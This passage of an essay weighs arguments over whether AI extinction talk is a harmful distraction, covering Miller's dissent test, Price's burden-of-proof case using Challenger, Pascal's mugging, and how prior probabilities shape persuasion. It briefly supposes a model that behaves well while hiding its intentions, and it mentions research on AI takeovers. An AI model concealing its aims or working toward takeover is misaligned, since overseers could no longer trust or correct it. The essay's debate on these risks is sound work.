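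Miller's revised test treats dissent as inappropriate if it fails any of three requirements. The dissent must come from a politically legitimate process, which might rule out massive lobbying. It must not impose risks unfairly. Its standards of evidence must also not make some result practically impossible to reach. For example, in one experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn died by the eighth day. In the next experiment, the industry's researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybirds.

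Both sides of the AI dispute can break the rule about evidence. A sceptic who will accept nothing short of an actual catastrophe sets a standard that no warning could meet in time. A believer who treats a dangerous model as proof of the danger, and a well-behaved one as proof that it is hiding its intentions, accepts no evidence as reassuring. Both sides might also break the lobbying rule, since each has political funds that spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. A test that could be used to dismiss nearly everyone in an argument isn't much use for deciding it, which is roughly what de Melo-Martín and Intemann would have predicted.

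### Price's low bar

Huw Price and Matthew Connelly replied to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, and Price later made a fuller case that doesn't require settling who is right about AI. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Price thinks ignoring a real danger of extinction would be far worse than worrying about an imaginary one, so he puts the burden on people who want to set the danger aside.

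His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that freezing weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice. Managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe. After the accident, engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100.

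Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit, that a risk to the whole species should be no higher than the risk we accept in commercial flying, which is about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By that standard, you would have to be extremely sure before dismissing the danger from AI. Price calls the dismissal by *Nature*'s editors "little short of reckless" and objects to their remarks about scientists' motives. He thinks decision-makers should treat attacks on a messenger as noise unless they bear on how credible the advice is.

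Price has an interest too, as a former director of the Cambridge centre. It matters less than it would if he were asking us to take his word, because he gives an argument whose steps we can check ourselves.

Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that risk managers nearly always work with rough expert judgements, and that NASA had no large statistical trials either. The second is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens some unimaginably large harm if you refuse. If tiny chances of vast harms always matter, you must hand it over once he makes the threat big enough. Price agrees that this is a reasonable worry in general, but says it isn't relevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

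The best reply to Price starts from that answer. If expert estimates are what distinguish AI from the mugger, the argument depends on those estimates being reliable. Price's rule covers how to act on a probability, but we still need some reason to trust the probability. A critic who thinks the experts are guessing, or would be alarmed whatever the facts were, will see little difference between AI and the mugger.

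Price's comparison with *Challenger* also assumes that a false alarm does little harm. NASA could have waited for a warmer day. But if *Nature*'s editors were right that doomsday talk encourages investment and a race between countries, such talk might even make a catastrophe more likely. Price treats the remark about investment as a slur on scientists' motives, but it is also a claim about consequences, and he doesn't weigh those consequences against the danger of ignoring the risk.

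Even if Price is right, passing a low threshold shows only that a subject deserves some attention. A one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths, fewer than die on the world's roads in a day, and might justify a small research group. A 5% chance comes to 400 million expected deaths and might justify a large part of what governments do. So Price has a good answer to *Nature*'s call to stop talking about doomsday, but not to Richards and colleagues, who objected only to making the risk a global priority.

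A person can also take the risk seriously but doubt that it needs much separate attention. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that AI could destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, and that because we have reason to work on those anyway, we need little separate research on AI takeovers. They reply that we may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. Another argument is that people will have many chances to intervene before anything terrible happens. Steven Pinker, for example, says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". That is sensible advice, but people can follow it only if they are paying attention when the chance comes.

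### Why the charge depends on the probability

Whether articles about extinction have displaced articles about present harms is a factual question. Calling that displacement a distraction adds the judgement that the articles that disappeared mattered more than the ones that replaced them. That judgement depends heavily on how likely extinction is.

Many critics would answer Scott Alexander's comparison with the police by imagining a police reformer who finds the newspapers full of stories about officers possessed by demons. She would say that demons don't exist and that every minute spent on them is wasted, rather than welcome the extra interest in police misconduct. From her point of view she'd be right, even if coverage of corruption hadn't fallen. To someone who finds AI extinction absurd, any attention to it is wasted in the same way, whatever the counts of articles or grants show.

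Testimony is also unlikely to change the mind of a reader who starts out thinking the risk is tiny. A warning that raises one reader's estimate from 5% to 14% would raise another's from one in a million to only three in a million. To bring the second reader up to 5%, the warning would have to be more than 50,000 times likelier if the risk were real than if it were not, and no expert's testimony is that reliable. This is probably why signed statements and resignations have persuaded so few of the firmest critics. These different starting estimates also mean that someone who thinks the risk is substantial can admit that extinction talk has displaced some work on present harms and still think the trade-off worthwhile.

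Tegmark's reversed charge also depends on how likely extinction is. A company that steers a conversation from extinction to bias has distracted people from something more important only if extinction is likely enough to outweigh the bias. If the risk is one in a billion, the company has helped people by changing the subject, whatever its reasons.

Whether extinction talk is a harmful distraction depends on what it produces and what it displaces, as well as on how probable extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can still object if the talk produces only the workshops and white papers Ryan Calo predicted, since these would take up attention without making anyone safer. A critic who thinks the risk is negligible has more reason to object if the coverage replaced an investigation of a welfare algorithm than if it replaced property news.
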